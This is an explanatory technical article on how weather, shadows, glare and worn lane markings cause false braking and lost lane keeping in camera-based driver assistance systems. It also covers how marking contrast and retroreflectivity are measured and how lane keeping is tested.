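# How weather, shadows and worn lane markings cause false braking and loss of lane keeping in camera-based driving systems

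## How a camera-based driving system sees the road and where it goes wrong

A camera-based driving system uses images of the road ahead to steer a car, control its speed, or both. Lane keeping uses the lane lines a camera detects to hold a car in its lane or steer it back. In the United States, the share of vehicles with lane keeping rose from 1.4 percent in model year 2015 to 86.3 percent in model year 2023, as Yang, Ding and colleagues note in *Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026). The cameras depend on visible light, so rain, low sun, tree shade, pale concrete and worn paint can all disrupt steering and braking. When this happens, the driver has to notice. Level 2 driver assistance steers and controls speed at the same time, and the driver must supervise it throughout.

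### From image to steering wheel

Carmakers keep their software secret, but openpilot, an open-source driver assistance program from comma.ai, is easier to examine. It runs on a device behind the windshield and works with many production cars. For *Level 2 Autonomous Driving on a Single Device* (2022), Chen, Tang and colleagues tested openpilot and rebuilt its central neural network. In the version they studied, the program shrank each camera frame to 512 by 256 pixels and passed two consecutive frames to the network. The network returned the lane lines, the road edges, the position and speed of vehicles ahead, and five candidate paths for the car. Each path consisted of 33 points in space and a confidence value.

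A perception model attaches a confidence score to each detection, and the system usually compares that score with a threshold before acting. To choose a path, however, openpilot took whichever of its five candidates had the highest confidence. This rule always yields a path, even when the road is so hard to read that all five are poor, so another part of the system has to check whether the view is good enough.

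Confidence also doesn't measure the paint itself. Two research groups used openpilot's lane-line confidence to judge production cars, but with different thresholds. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles*, treated anything under 80 percent as problematic detection, while Yang and colleagues counted perception as poor only below 50 percent.

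The software uses the path to work out how sharply the car should turn and how much it should speed up or slow down, then sends commands to the steering, throttle and brakes. A later comma.ai design merges several of these steps. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) describe a network that computes the desired curvature and acceleration directly from about two seconds of camera images. It still computes lane lines, but only to draw them on the screen, so a clear line on the display doesn't prove that the car is steering by it. Goff and colleagues add that most products still apply hand-written rules to the output of a perception layer. In those cars, the system can stop steering when it loses track of a lane line.

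A car can also leave its lane when the camera has detected the lines correctly. Wang and colleagues sorted the failures they found into perception, planning and control. In a merge with clearly detected lines, a Hyundai Ioniq 5 moved 0.4 metres to the left as the right-hand line shifted, and its lane keeping then disengaged. A Ford Mach-E stayed centred where a lane split off, and the researchers guess that its planner followed the unchanged left line. In a sharp left-hand curve, the Ioniq 5 drifted 1.2 metres to the right because its steering could not build up force quickly enough. Investigators therefore have to rule out planning and control failures before attributing a lane departure to the lane markings.

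The last step in the processing chain is the lane display on the dashboard. Yang and colleagues decoded the signals that three manufacturers' systems send to it. Toyota's signal is a state (detected or not detected), Hyundai's is a level from 0 to 3, and Honda's is a probability. Each signal is the system's own assessment of its perception, and the driver has no direct way to check it.

### Three functions that drivers confuse

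*Driver Assistance Technologies*, a consumer guide from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, separately defines three functions that can use the same detections. Lane keeping adjusts the steering. The guide distinguishes between continuous lane centering and a correction made when the car drifts, but studies of production cars often call both lane keeping. Adaptive cruise control, when the driver has it on, keeps a set distance from the vehicle in front. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes by itself when a crash is imminent.

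Lane keeping relies on thin painted lines. When it fails, it tends to let the car drift, make a wrong steering correction or switch off. Adaptive cruise control adjusts speed all the time, so it has many more chances to slow the car unnecessarily than automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes rarely but hard. Tesla warns in *Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings*, part of its owner's manual, that cruise control may react to vehicles or objects that do not exist and may cancel at any time. It adds that cruise control "is not a collision warning or avoidance system". AEB can fail to prevent a crash, or it can brake sharply for no reason in front of following traffic.

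Inconsistent names make the confusion worse. The National Academies' *Evaluating and Delivering Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) Education* (2025) lists a dozen names for adaptive cruise control and gives "Lane Keeping Assist System" as a name for lane centering. In *Do I have it?*, Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,487 US owners whose cars had adaptive cruise control and lane keeping as standard. Of these owners, 17.1 percent wrongly believed their cars had no adaptive cruise control, and 29.4 percent wrongly believed they had no lane keeping.

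Much of what is known about false braking (braking or sharp slowing when nothing ahead requires it, which drivers call phantom braking) comes from drivers' accounts, which may not show which system slowed the car. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), an interview study, one Tesla owner described an "automatic emergency brake" that cut the car's speed from 80 to about 40 miles an hour on a clear day. The owner looked for a record of the event and found none. Either automatic emergency braking or cruise control could have slowed the car, and an engineer would look for the fault in a different place depending on which it was.

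### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar

A vision-only system perceives the road ahead using only cameras. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) works this way, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a summary of a defect investigation. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it also developed degradation detection, software that checks whether the cameras can still see well enough.

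Sensor fusion combines cameras with radar or with lidar, which measures distance by laser. The sensors have different strengths. Apollo, an open driving platform from the Chinese company Baidu, relies more on the camera for an object's position across the road and more on the radar for its distance ahead.

A car that combines camera and radar data can brake for a vehicle that only the camera detects. *Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2021) describes openpilot logic that allowed this. The program checked whether the camera had detected any vehicle with more than 50 percent confidence, then looked for a matching radar detection. If it found none, it used the camera's estimate anyway, so it could accept a nonexistent vehicle that the camera reported with 60 percent confidence. Another design in the same paper uses the camera's lane lines to discard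 radar echoes from stationary objects outside the lane. Such a filter is reasonable because radar picks up many signs and guardrails, but it makes braking depend on how well the camera reads the lane markings. If the camera puts the lane in the wrong place, the filter can keep the wrong echoes.

Openpilot's steering relied on camera data alone, without radar. If a carmaker's lane keeping works the same way, worn markings can disrupt it even in a car that has radar.

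### What a Level 2 driver must do

The levels come from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). At Level 2, the person in the driver's seat "must constantly supervise" and must steer, brake or accelerate as needed, according to SAE's chart as reproduced in PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). That person is driving even with both feet off the pedals. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) allows for crash avoidance features, such as AEB, in vehicles at any level.

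Supervision includes knowing the roads, weather, light and speeds the system's maker designed it for. Tesla, for example, intends Autosteer for controlled-access highways and tells drivers not to use it in construction zones. Supervision also includes knowing whether steering and speed control are both working. *Multimodal interface and reliability displays* points out that in a sharp bend, lane centering can reach its limit and return steering to the driver while the car continues to regulate its speed.

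It is doubtful that people can do all this. The law assumes that a driver will recognise a malfunction and respond at once, but *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, a simulator study, cites earlier findings that people behave differently once a car is partly driving itself. The review *Beyond adaptive cruise control and lane centering control* also describes a survey in which 47 percent of adaptive cruise control owners had misconceptions about the system, such as the belief that it has no difficulty with a stationary vehicle.

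### Hits, misses and false alarms

Any detector has four possible outcomes. A hit is a signal when the thing is there, and a miss is silence when it is there. A false alarm is a signal when nothing is there, and a correct silence is silence when nothing is there. Three measures summarise them:

- Sensitivity = hits ÷ (hits + misses)
- Specificity = correct silences ÷ (correct silences + false alarms)
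- Positive predictive value = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms)

Yang and colleagues estimated how often the lane display in 13 production models reads "not detected" when the markings are hard to perceive. Because nobody can label every second of driving with certainty, they used a statistical model that compares the display with openpilot's confidence and the driver's steering. They estimated that the markings were hard to perceive 13 percent of the time, or 130 of every 1,000 seconds. The display reads "not detected" in about 61 of those 130 seconds. It also reads "not detected" in about 139 of the other 870, when the markings are not hard to perceive.

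The markings are not perceivable in 130 seconds, and 61 of those are "not detected" seconds, a sensitivity of 0.47. The markings are perceivable in 870 seconds, and 731 of those are not flagged as "not detected", a specificity of 0.84. The positive predictive value is 61 ÷ 200, about 0.30, so the markings are perceivable in roughly seven in ten "not detected" seconds.

People often mistake sensitivity for positive predictive value. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* gives the example of a test that is positive in 86 percent of patients with prostate cancer. A positive result does not make cancer almost certain, because the probability also depends on how common the cancer is. Suppose only 10 seconds in 1,000 were degraded. With sensitivity and specificity unchanged, the display would produce about 5 hits and 158 false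 alarms, and the positive predictive value would fall to 3 percent. Yang and colleagues drew their data from deliberately difficult driving, so they expect a positive predictive value below 0.30 on ordinary roads.

False activations are an even bigger problem for emergency braking because imminent crashes are so rare. A detector that evaluates 10 million scenes, of which 100 require braking, might catch 99 of those and fire wrongly in only one of every 10,000 others. It would still produce about 1,000 false activations, or about ten for each correct one. Raising the confidence threshold would prevent some of them but cause more misses.

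### One patch of shade, four failures

A car's software runs several detectors at once, and the same kind of error has a different effect in each.

| What the software must detect | Effect of a miss | Effect of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| A lane line | The car loses the lane | The car steers by a shadow edge or a pavement seam |
| An obstacle ahead | The car fails to brake | False braking |
| A degraded view | Silent failure | A needless warning or drop-out |

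For example, a car travelling at 90 kilometres an hour on a sunny road with worn lines takes two seconds to cross 50 metres of tree shade. Flecks of sunlight on the asphalt there may be brighter than the shaded paint, and the shadow has sharper edges than the line.

The car may lose the lane when the software's confidence in a worn line falls, or when the software fits a line to the edge of a shadow. The car may then drift or steer the wrong way. Nissan warns in its 2025 Leaf manual that faded markers and sharply contrasting shadows can make the camera miss lane markers or detect them incorrectly.

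A camera-based system may brake for a shadow across the lane. If the shadow resembles an object, and the system's confidence in that detection stays above the threshold for long enough, cruise control slows the car or automatic emergency braking stops it hard. Tesla warns in its manual about braking for objects that do not exist but does not mention shadows, so the manual alone cannot establish that shadows are a cause.

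A camera-based system may sound a chime or drop out needlessly, switching itself off or suspending a function. This happens when its confidence dips briefly, even though the car is still centred and its perception is still adequate. Polestar lists worn markings and strong shadows among the situations in which its Pilot Assist may deactivate automatically. If the software really cannot find the lane, however, giving up the steering with a clear warning is the right response.

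The display may also keep showing a detected lane while perception is poor. This is called silent failure, and it can occur in the same two seconds as a lost lane. Yang and colleagues consider it more damaging than a nuisance alert because the driver gets no signal when a lane departure is most likely.

### Two meanings of "reduced engagement"

These failures can reduce engagement with the system, either by making it available for less of the drive or by interrupting it more often. Sixty one-second drop-outs in an hour and a single one-minute drop-out both leave the system available for 98.3 percent of the time, but they place very different demands on the driver. Yang and colleagues therefore measure how often the lane display switches to "not detected" separately from how long it stays that way.

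False braking can also lead drivers to use the system less. The owner whose car braked from 80 miles an hour did not use the system for about a month. Another Tesla driver in the same interviews became anxious at each false braking event and left Autopilot immediately. Needless warnings can have a similar effect, because drivers learn to discount them or switch the function off. Drivers who switch off AEB lose its protection against crashes. The University of Melbourne's *Driver assist technology saves lives* cites US data in which AEB cuts rear-end collisions by half.

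Availability and drivers' trust can move in opposite directions. A system that fails without alerting the driver stays engaged, so its availability looks excellent. A system that suspends steering whenever the lines become unreadable has lower availability but may still keep its drivers' trust. To distinguish these cases, a log has to record more than the hours engaged. It also needs to show whether the driver or the system ended each period of use, and what the cameras could detect at the time.

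## Measuring what rain, shadow, glare and wear do to a lane marking

To record what the cameras could detect when a system failed, an engineer has to measure the road and the weather, because labels such as "faded" and "rainy" are too loose. A worn line can be easy to find on dark asphalt and nearly invisible on pale concrete, and rain that hardly matters at noon can hide the same line at night. Road engineers mostly measure contrast, which is the brightness of the line relative to the pavement, and retroreflectivity, which is how much headlight light the line sends back to the car. Neither gives a sharp limit. Yang and colleagues point out that no agreed standard exists for whether a marking is perceivable, because that also depends on the light, the weather and the camera.

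### Contrast in daylight

Contrast is the difference in brightness between a marking and the pavement, relative to the pavement:

contrast = (marking brightness − pavement brightness) ÷ pavement brightness

In even daylight, a surface's brightness is proportional to its reflectance, the share of light it reflects. Suppose white paint has a reflectance of 0.6, asphalt 0.1 and pale concrete 0.35. The paint's contrast is then (0.6 − 0.1) ÷ 0.1 = 5 on asphalt, but only (0.6 − 0.35) ÷ 0.35, or about 0.7, on concrete.

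Wear lowers contrast by uncovering the pavement. If half the paint has flaked off, a distant camera blends the remaining paint with the gaps. On asphalt, the average reflectance is then 0.35 and the contrast is 2.5, while on concrete the contrast is about 0.36. With these figures, a half-worn line on asphalt still has more than three times the contrast of a fresh line on concrete.

Real roads give similar results. In *Assessing Pavement Markings for Automated Vehicle Readiness*, Pike, Shirinzad and colleagues (2024) measured newly painted lane lines on a concrete highway near Moorhead, Minnesota. They used the luminance coefficient, a measure of how bright a surface looks to a driver in diffuse daylight. The lines averaged 187 to 202 and the concrete 100, so the contrast was only 0.9 to 1.0. On two stretches, road crews had added black paint beside or behind the white. The black paint measured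 83, which raises the contrast where white meets black to about 1.3 or 1.4.

Some engineers also use "contrast" to mean the ratio of marking brightness to pavement brightness. A ratio of 3:1 is a contrast of 2 by the formula above, so anyone comparing thresholds from different studies has to check which definition each study uses.

A camera image does not preserve the contrast that a lane marking has on the road. For *Machine detectability of road markings analysed with classical image processing techniques*, Biermeier, Kemper and colleagues (2025) photographed white lines on nine 100-metre segments of a German motorway. The lines' daytime contrast ranged from 0.8 to 2.75 on the road, but only from 0.51 to 0.81 in the dry daytime images. Among the smoother lines, those with more contrast on the road had slightly less in the image. The researchers think the likely cause is saturation, because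 whiter paint cannot make a pixel brighter once it has reached its maximum value. All of the lines were still brighter than the level at which German guidelines recommend renewal, so the relationship between contrast on the road and in the image could be stronger for badly worn paint.

### Glass beads and wet nights

At night the car's headlights have to light the lane marking. Ordinary paint scatters most of the beam away from the car, so road crews drop small glass beads into it. Each bead bends incoming light towards its back surface, where the pigment reflects it, then bends it again on the way out, roughly back towards the headlights. Retroreflectivity is the resulting brightness, in millicandela per square metre, per lux of headlight light reaching the marking. The standard measurement simulates a driver's view of the road 30 metres ahead.

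Pavement has no reflective beads, so a dry line usually stands out far better at night than by day. On the Minnesota highway, the concrete had a retroreflectivity of 17 and the new lines 291 to 425, giving a nighttime contrast of 16 to 24. The daytime contrast on the same road was about 1.

A film of water removes much of this advantage. Light bends less when it passes from water into glass than from air into glass, so the beads no longer focus it properly. According to *Effects of the Wet Retroreflectivity and Luminance of Pavement Markings* (2019), a conventional marking under water sends a substantial part of the light away from the driver or camera. The top of the film also acts as a mirror, reflecting the car's own beam forward and light from traffic signs and other lamps into the lens.

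Markings with a coarse texture perform better in the wet because water drains off them and their peaks stand above it. Biermeier and colleagues photographed flat lines, with less than 2 millimetres of texture, and structured lines, with 2.5 to 4 millimetres, in dry weather and in light rain. They calculated contrast and an edge score, which measures whether software could separate the line's edges from everything else on the road. To get the score, they divided the brightness threshold that keeps 80 percent of the line's edge pixels by the threshold that rejects 99 percent of the other pixels. A single threshold can do both when the score is above 1, but not when it is below 1.

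| Average for white lines | Day, dry | Night, dry | Night, light rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast, flat | 0.67 | 4.98 | 1.16 |
| Contrast, structured | 0.63 | 4.87 | 3.98 |
| Edge score, flat | 6.0 | 22.5 | 1.2 |
| Edge score, structured | 7.6 | 24.0 | 5.0 |

Flat lines have lower edge scores on a wet night than on a dry day, because water blurs their edges and adds bright reflections elsewhere on the road. Their contrast is higher on the wet night, so contrast alone would suggest that they are easier to find then. Four of the six flat lines had edge scores below 1 in the rain, while all eight structured lines scored above 1.

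Across marking types, dry retroreflectivity did not predict how well a line showed up in the rain. One flat tape had a dry reading of 374 and an edge score of 0.48 in the rain, while a structured line with a dry reading of only 265 scored 8.45. Within each type, lines with higher dry readings tended to have more contrast on the wet road, but across types the texture mattered more. The tape had started with about 2 millimetres of texture, which traffic had worn down to between 0.5 and 1.5 millimetres.

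Lidar would not have solved the problem in the rain. It detected the flat lines easily on the dry road at night, but in the rain their average lidar contrast fell from 3.19 to 0.67, below their contrast in the camera images.

### When a shadow outshines the line

Shade can make a line much harder to pick out even though it leaves the contrast, as the formula defines it, unchanged. Suppose, for illustration, that sunlit asphalt has a brightness of 10 and sunlit paint 60, and that a shadow cuts the light tenfold. Inside the shadow, the asphalt's brightness is 1 and the paint's is 6, so the line's contrast is still 5. But brightness changes by 9 at the edge of the shadow, from 10 to 1, and by only 5 at the edge of the shaded line, from 1 to 6. Software that ranks edges by the size of this change will therefore rank the shadow's edge above the line's.

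The shadow's edge is the larger step whenever sunlit pavement is brighter than shaded paint. This happens when the shade dims the light by more than the ratio of paint brightness to pavement brightness:

- Fresh paint on asphalt (60 to 10): the shade must dim the light more than 6 times.
- Half-worn paint on asphalt (35 to 10): more than 3.5 times.
- Fresh paint on pale concrete (60 to 35): more than about 1.7 times.

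On concrete, even a light shadow can produce a stronger edge than the lane line does. When it does, flecks of sunlit pavement under a tree are also brighter than the shaded paint around them.

The camera's exposure makes a shaded marking even harder to detect. If the sunlit paint just reaches the top of a 255-level brightness scale, about 210 levels separate paint from asphalt in the sun and only about 21 separate them in the shade. Sensor noise and compression obscure some of that difference. A longer exposure would bring out the shaded line but turn the sunlit road white, so many car cameras combine several exposures in one image.

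A trained neural network learns that lane lines have a certain width, run towards the horizon and come in pairs, so it does not simply choose the largest step in brightness. A ragged tree shadow fits few of these patterns, but the shadow of a guardrail or kerbside wall fits more because it runs along the road like a lane line.

### Low sun, fog, spray and a dirty windscreen

Several kinds of bad visibility work in the same way: they add light to the image that did not come from the road surface. If this extra light falls equally on line and pavement, the difference between them stays the same but the pavement looks brighter:

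contrast = (marking brightness − pavement brightness) ÷ (pavement brightness + extra light)

With the paint at 60 and the asphalt at 10, extra light of 40 reduces the contrast from 5 to 1.

When the sun is low ahead of the car, its light scatters inside the lens and off dirt on the windscreen. On a wet road, it also reflects off the water film into the camera. The asphalt can then look as bright as the paint, or brighter, so the line disappears or shows up as a dark stripe. If both reach the sensor's maximum, later processing cannot recover the line. Wang and colleagues list lines overexposed by direct sun among the common causes of detection failure in production cars.

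Pike and colleagues measured the effect of glare on Highway 290 outside Houston. They drove a camera east into the morning sun and west with the sun behind it, then ran a lane-finding program on the video. They scored the program with F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value on a scale from 0 to 1. Where a black stripe followed each white one, the score was 0.88 westbound and 0.66 eastbound. Where black paint bordered the white, the score was low in both directions, at 0.62 westbound and 0.60 eastbound. Plain white lines scored 0.51 but were tested only eastbound, so the results don't show how much black paint helps without glare. The two directions also used different carriageways, so glare may not explain the whole difference between them.

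Fog adds its own light and blocks some of the light from the road. A standard approximation for the share of light that crosses a distance *d* without being scattered is e^(−3*d*/*V*), where *V* is the visibility. If visibility is 100 metres and the line is 50 metres ahead, about 22 percent of the road's light gets through. If the fog itself has a brightness of 100 on the scale used above, the asphalt appears as about 80 and the paint as about 91, and the contrast drops from 5 to 0.14. At 10 metres the contrast would still be about 1.1, so the camera may detect the line beside the car but lose it farther ahead, where it is needed for steering. At night the car's own headlights light up the fog.

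Spray from other vehicles acts like patchy, fast-changing fog. It thickens behind a lorry and may clear a second later, so hourly rainfall is a poor guide to what the camera could see. Wang and colleagues also note that spray can cover the line. Snow can also cover the line, and it has little contrast with white paint. If snow has a reflectance of 0.8 and paint 0.6, the paint is slightly darker than its surroundings, with a contrast of −0.25. Wheel tracks through the snow form long, dark, high-contrast stripes that may not follow the lane.

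Dirt on the windscreen is too close to the camera to be in focus, so it appears as a faint haze over part of the image and brightens when the sun hits it. A raindrop acts like a small lens, bending or smearing the view behind it until the wiper passes. Both stay in the same part of the image while the road moves past, which distinguishes them from a fault in the paint.

Heavy rain, spray, fog, snow and low sun have been measured much less than dry roads and light rain. Biermeier and colleagues list all five as conditions that researchers still need to study with their method.

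### Cracks, patches and reflections that look like lines

Even when a lane line is clear, software can mistake other marks on the road for it. Road crews fill cracks with bitumen, leaving narrow, continuous strips that often run along the lane. In dry, even light the strip is darker than the pavement, so software that looks for a bright stripe can reject it. When the strip is wet or the sun is low, its smooth surface reflects more light than the rough pavement and can look like a bright stripe. Pike and colleagues report that in 2018 the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, a US trade group, asked for fewer tar lines and concrete joints running parallel to the lane. Leftover paint from roadworks creates a similar problem.

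Such false lines depend on the light. On one German segment, the edge of an asphalt patch was strong enough by day to risk a false detection but vanished at night. On a wet night, the reflection of a traffic sign posed the same risk. A daytime survey would have missed the reflection, so someone investigating a lane departure should revisit the road in the same weather and at the same time of day as the departure.

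### What the detection studies found

The best-known US attempt to set a threshold is a project of the National Cooperative Highway Research Program (NCHRP), which does research for state road agencies. According to Roads & Bridges' *A clear line of sight*, the project aimed to find which marking characteristics make machine detection reliable. Researchers at the Texas A&M Transportation Institute varied the markings' colour, retroreflectivity and pattern, and tested them at several speeds, by day and night, in wet and dry conditions, and in sun glare. According to Pike and colleagues' summary, a contrast of 2.5 or more gave reliable detection in most cases. Sun glare reduced the system's confidence more than anything else, and higher speeds and broken lines also lowered it.

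The figure of 2.5 is hard to apply because the summary does not say whether it is a ratio or a difference relative to the pavement. It also may not carry over to other software. In their own closed-course test in Texas, Pike and colleagues laid out panels of marking material and compared a lane-finding program's output with hand-marked positions. The four types of 4-inch panel reflected 1.8 to 2.9 times as large a share of daylight as the pavement did, which is a relative difference of 0.8 to 1.9. The program's daytime scores for all four types were between 0.702 and 0.709, even though a threshold of 2.5 would have passed only some of them as a ratio and none as a relative difference.

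Higher retroreflectivity improved night-time scores, but not in proportion to the increase. The brightest panels, with a retroreflectivity of about 1,200, scored 0.824, and the dimmest, at about 90, scored 0.786. These panels were on opposite sides of the same lane, so the bright line may have helped the program place the dim one. The amount of paint made a bigger difference. At night, the score was 0.87 with 10-foot stripes and 30-foot gaps, and 0.73 with 40-foot gaps. By day, the scores were 0.72 and 0.66.

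In Minnesota the same team used a Mobileye camera system, a type that many carmakers install, which reports its confidence and how far ahead it can follow a line. Confidence was nearly useless for comparing markings, because almost every reading on the test sections was 0.96 or 0.97. Repainting a dull stretch of Interstate 94 raised the daytime average only from 0.966 to 0.970. Distance was more informative, since the camera followed brighter lines significantly farther at night on open roads around Minneapolis. The researchers could measure retroreflectivity at only a few of these sites, so they estimated brightness from the grey levels in their images.

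A Swedish study by Lundkvist and Fors, also summarised by Pike and colleagues, tested lane departure warning on public roads. On main roads the systems worked 99 percent of the time by day and by night. The figure fell to 92 percent on rainy nights and to 50 percent when cars drove into extreme low sun. This agrees with the NCHRP finding that glare does more harm than rain, at least where the markings are good.

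It is less clear whether wider lines help. A wider line covers more pixels in the camera image. In the German team's images, a 4-inch line 50 metres ahead would be roughly four pixels across and a 6-inch line roughly six. An earlier static test found that 6-inch panels did better, particularly at longer distances, and another found some benefit in poor visibility. In the Texas daytime test, however, the 6-inch panels scored lower, at about 0.66 against 0.70. Pike and colleagues still recommend 6-inch lines for Minnesota, but they concede that their evidence is inconclusive because they had no badly worn 6-inch lines to test, and extra width should matter most when lines are badly worn.

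In Australia and New Zealand, Austroads' *Road marking practice to support new and future vehicles* combined a literature review with trials on and off the road. It found that contrast is critical to detecting lane markings, and judged the contrast ratios in Austroads' 2018 marking specification appropriate. It also found that line width, lane width and continuity affect detection.

### Do levels set for human eyes suit cameras?

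A final rule by the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA, 2022) amended the national standard for signs and markings to set a minimum retroreflectivity of 50 millicandela per square metre per lux on a dry road. The minimum applies to lengthwise markings on roads open to the public with speed limits of 35 miles an hour or more, but agencies have options on roads where lighting or low traffic makes the markings less critical (Federal Register, 2022). For roads with limits of 70 miles an hour or more, the rule recommends 100 but does not require it (University of Delaware).

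The rule took effect on 6 September 2022 and gave agencies until 6 September 2026 to adopt a method for keeping their markings at or above the minimum. An agency that applies its method diligently has some latitude for isolated worn spots or snow plough damage, so a driver on a US road in December 2026 cannot assume that every line reaches 50.

Pike and colleagues also report more demanding proposals. EuroRAP, a European road safety body, published its levels in 2011, and the European Union Road Federation (ERF) backed them in 2013 for both human drivers and cameras.

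| Origin of the level | Dry night | Wet night | Other requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal rule | 50 (100 recommended at 70 mph or more) | No level in the 50 minimum | |
| Lundkvist and Fors | 70 | 20 | By day, a luminance coefficient of at least 85, and 5 above the pavement |
| EuroRAP and ERF | 150 | 35 | Lines at least 150 mm wide |

For dry nights, the US minimum retroreflectivity of 50 is close to what a camera seems to need. The pavements that Pike and colleagues measured had a retroreflectivity of 17 to 20, which gives a line at 50 a contrast of 1.5 to 1.9. If the NCHRP figure of 2.5 is a simple ratio of line to pavement, the line needs only 43 to 50, so the US minimum is just high enough. If it is a contrast as defined here, the line needs 60 to 70, so the US minimum is too low. The Swedish level of 70 is at the top of that range.

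Rain is a bigger gap, because a dry reading, however high, is no evidence that a camera will find the line in the rain. The German tape with a dry reading of 374 had more than seven times the US minimum, but on a wet night no single threshold could separate its edges from the rest of the road.

A line can comfortably pass the US night-time minimum and still be hard to see at noon, so the minimum is also a poor guide to daylight visibility. The older white edge line on the Minnesota highway had a retroreflectivity of 123, less than half that of the new lane lines, but was almost as bright as they were by day. Its contrast with the concrete was still only about 0.8. Proposed daylight limits differ widely. A line that just met both Swedish limits, 85 for the marking and 80 for the pavement, would have a contrast of 0.06. Biermeier and colleagues attribute such disagreements partly to undisclosed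 image features in commercial camera systems and partly to studies that measure only contrast.

Retroreflectivity is still the more practical measure, because an instrument on a moving vehicle can record it, whereas crews have to measure the luminance coefficient on foot. When Florida's transportation department, FDOT, tested a vehicle-mounted system on runs of up to 6 miles, the retroreflectivity readings were stable and agreed well with those from handheld instruments. Ambient light and pavement condition limited the contrast readings.

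Cost has also held back wider lines. According to Pike and colleagues, federal regulators proposed making 6 inches the normal width on freeways and most faster roads, but dropped the requirement from the December 2023 edition of the national standard. Agencies had objected to the expense, and some warned that they might stop marking roads where lines were optional. In the new edition, regulators encourage but do not require wider use of 6-inch lines, to help both drivers and automated systems. They also advise agencies to consider contrast markings on light-coloured pavement.

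Minimum levels may not be enough for all human drivers either. Earlier FHWA research cautioned that drivers over 62 may need brighter markings than it recommended, and that it had not considered glare from oncoming vehicles. Pike and colleagues advise Minnesota to exceed the federal minimum and to maintain markings on all roads, including those the rule leaves out. They do not say how far to exceed the minimum, because too few of the lines they tested were poor enough to show where detection fails.

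## Testing lane keeping on worn, wet and low-contrast markings

A lane-keeping test has to show how a particular car responds to lane markings, not just measure their contrast and retroreflectivity. These properties are often closely linked to the car's response. Storsæter, Pitera and McCormack (2021) used retroreflectivity readings to predict whether a car's lane departure warning would detect the markings on 200 kilometres of road, and were right in 92 to 98 percent of cases. But a car can still drift over a line it has detected, or stay centred after losing one. Yang and colleagues point out that engineers have no generally accepted way to evaluate lane keeping beyond the regulatory minimum. In practice, engineers use four methods.

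| Method | Usual measure | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Scored image sets | Detection score | To compare versions of a lane-finding network |
| Simulation | Position in the lane | To try rare or dangerous combinations, or vary one condition in small steps |
| Test track | Line crossings and distance to the line | To compare cars or conditions repeatably |
| Ordinary roads with logged signals | Drop-outs per distance, position in the lane | To find failures that nobody thought to stage |

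### Scored image sets

Developers test a lane-finding network on an image set, a collection of road pictures in which people have marked the lane lines, and compare the network's lines with the marked ones. The usual scores are accuracy (the share of marked points the network gets right) and F1. According to *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021), these scores became the standard after the TuSimple challenge, a 2017 competition. Wang and colleagues note that the best networks exceed 97 percent accuracy on the TuSimple pictures, so this score barely distinguishes them.

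CULane, a larger set from Beijing published in 2018, sorts its test pictures by type of difficulty. "Shadow" pictures have shade across the road, "dazzle light" pictures have glare, and "no line" pictures show lanes whose markings are missing or too faint to see. People labeled the no-line pictures by drawing each line where the surroundings implied it should be, and the network has to make the same inference. CLRNet, a network published by Zheng and colleagues in 2022, had an F1 score of about 94 percent on normal pictures, 83 in shadow, 75 in glare and 55 with no line. Part of the drop on no-line pictures may come from the labels, since people can disagree about where an invisible line runs.

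LanEvil, a 2024 benchmark, has about 90,000 pictures of 94 simulated scenes, with 14 kinds of misleading cue such as shadows, reflections and tyre marks. On average, these cues cut the F1 score of popular networks by 10.7 percent and their accuracy by 5.4 percent. Shadows did the most damage, cutting accuracy by 7.4 percent.

A high detection score can hide a dangerous gap because the test scores each picture separately. Suppose a camera takes 20 pictures a second for a minute and the network misses the line in 60 of the 1,200. The score is 95 percent whether the misses are scattered or consecutive. The car can bridge a scattered miss by using the picture before it, but if all 60 come in a row, the car travels for three seconds without a detected line. At 72 kilometres an hour it covers 60 metres in that time, and a sideways drift of 0.3 metres a second carries it 0.9 metres off course.

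The 2021 robustness study argues that the conventional scores have fundamental limits for judging lane centring, so it also evaluated the networks end to end in driving scenarios. Image sets remain the quickest way to check whether a software change has made detection worse. Outsiders usually can't use them to test a production car because the carmaker gives no access to the network.

### Simulation

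In a simulator, each steering command changes the next image, so detection errors affect the car's path, which engineers can score by how far the car strays from the lane centre. Yang and colleagues cite one project that models imperfect perception of markings and the resulting drift, and another that connects a real camera and a lane-finding algorithm to a detailed vehicle model in rain and fog. LanEvil also tested openpilot and Apollo in simulation and found that the false cues could lead to wrong driving decisions.

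Simulated results depend on how accurately the program models light and steering. A program that draws rain as grey streaks but leaves out the mirror-like film of water on the road, or draws a low sun without scatter in the lens, will make the lines too easy to find. If the simulated wheels turn instantly, the car will stay in its lane on bends where a real car with limited steering force cannot.

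Engineers should therefore first reproduce some track runs in the simulator, and trust it in new conditions only if the car's simulated and real paths match. They can then lower the simulated sun one degree at a time or wear the paint away in steps, neither of which is practical outdoors.

### Test tracks

On a track, a driver or steering robot steers the car towards a lane line while satellite positioning records its path to within a few centimetres. In tests reported by Nguyen, Famiglietti and colleagues (2021) in *Testing and Analysis of Lane Departure Warning and Lane Keeping Assist*, cars drifted at an average of 0.44 metres a second. Lane departure warnings came 0.76 seconds before the car reached the line. Corrective steering began 0.66 seconds before, but the outer tyres still went an average of 4 centimetres past the line. A test that fails a car whenever a tyre crosses the line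 would therefore fail many normal corrections.

Lane departure warning systems also fail on markings in perfect condition. In *Testing the Robustness of Commercial Lane Departure Warning Systems*, Re, Kriston and colleagues (2021) drove a light truck and a passenger car towards different types of such markings at various speeds, and both vehicles gave no warning in around 10 percent of trials. The type of marking affected how close each vehicle came to the line before the warning sounded, as did the direction of drift for the truck. Tests on worn markings therefore need a baseline from perfect ones to show how much wear adds to the failure rate.

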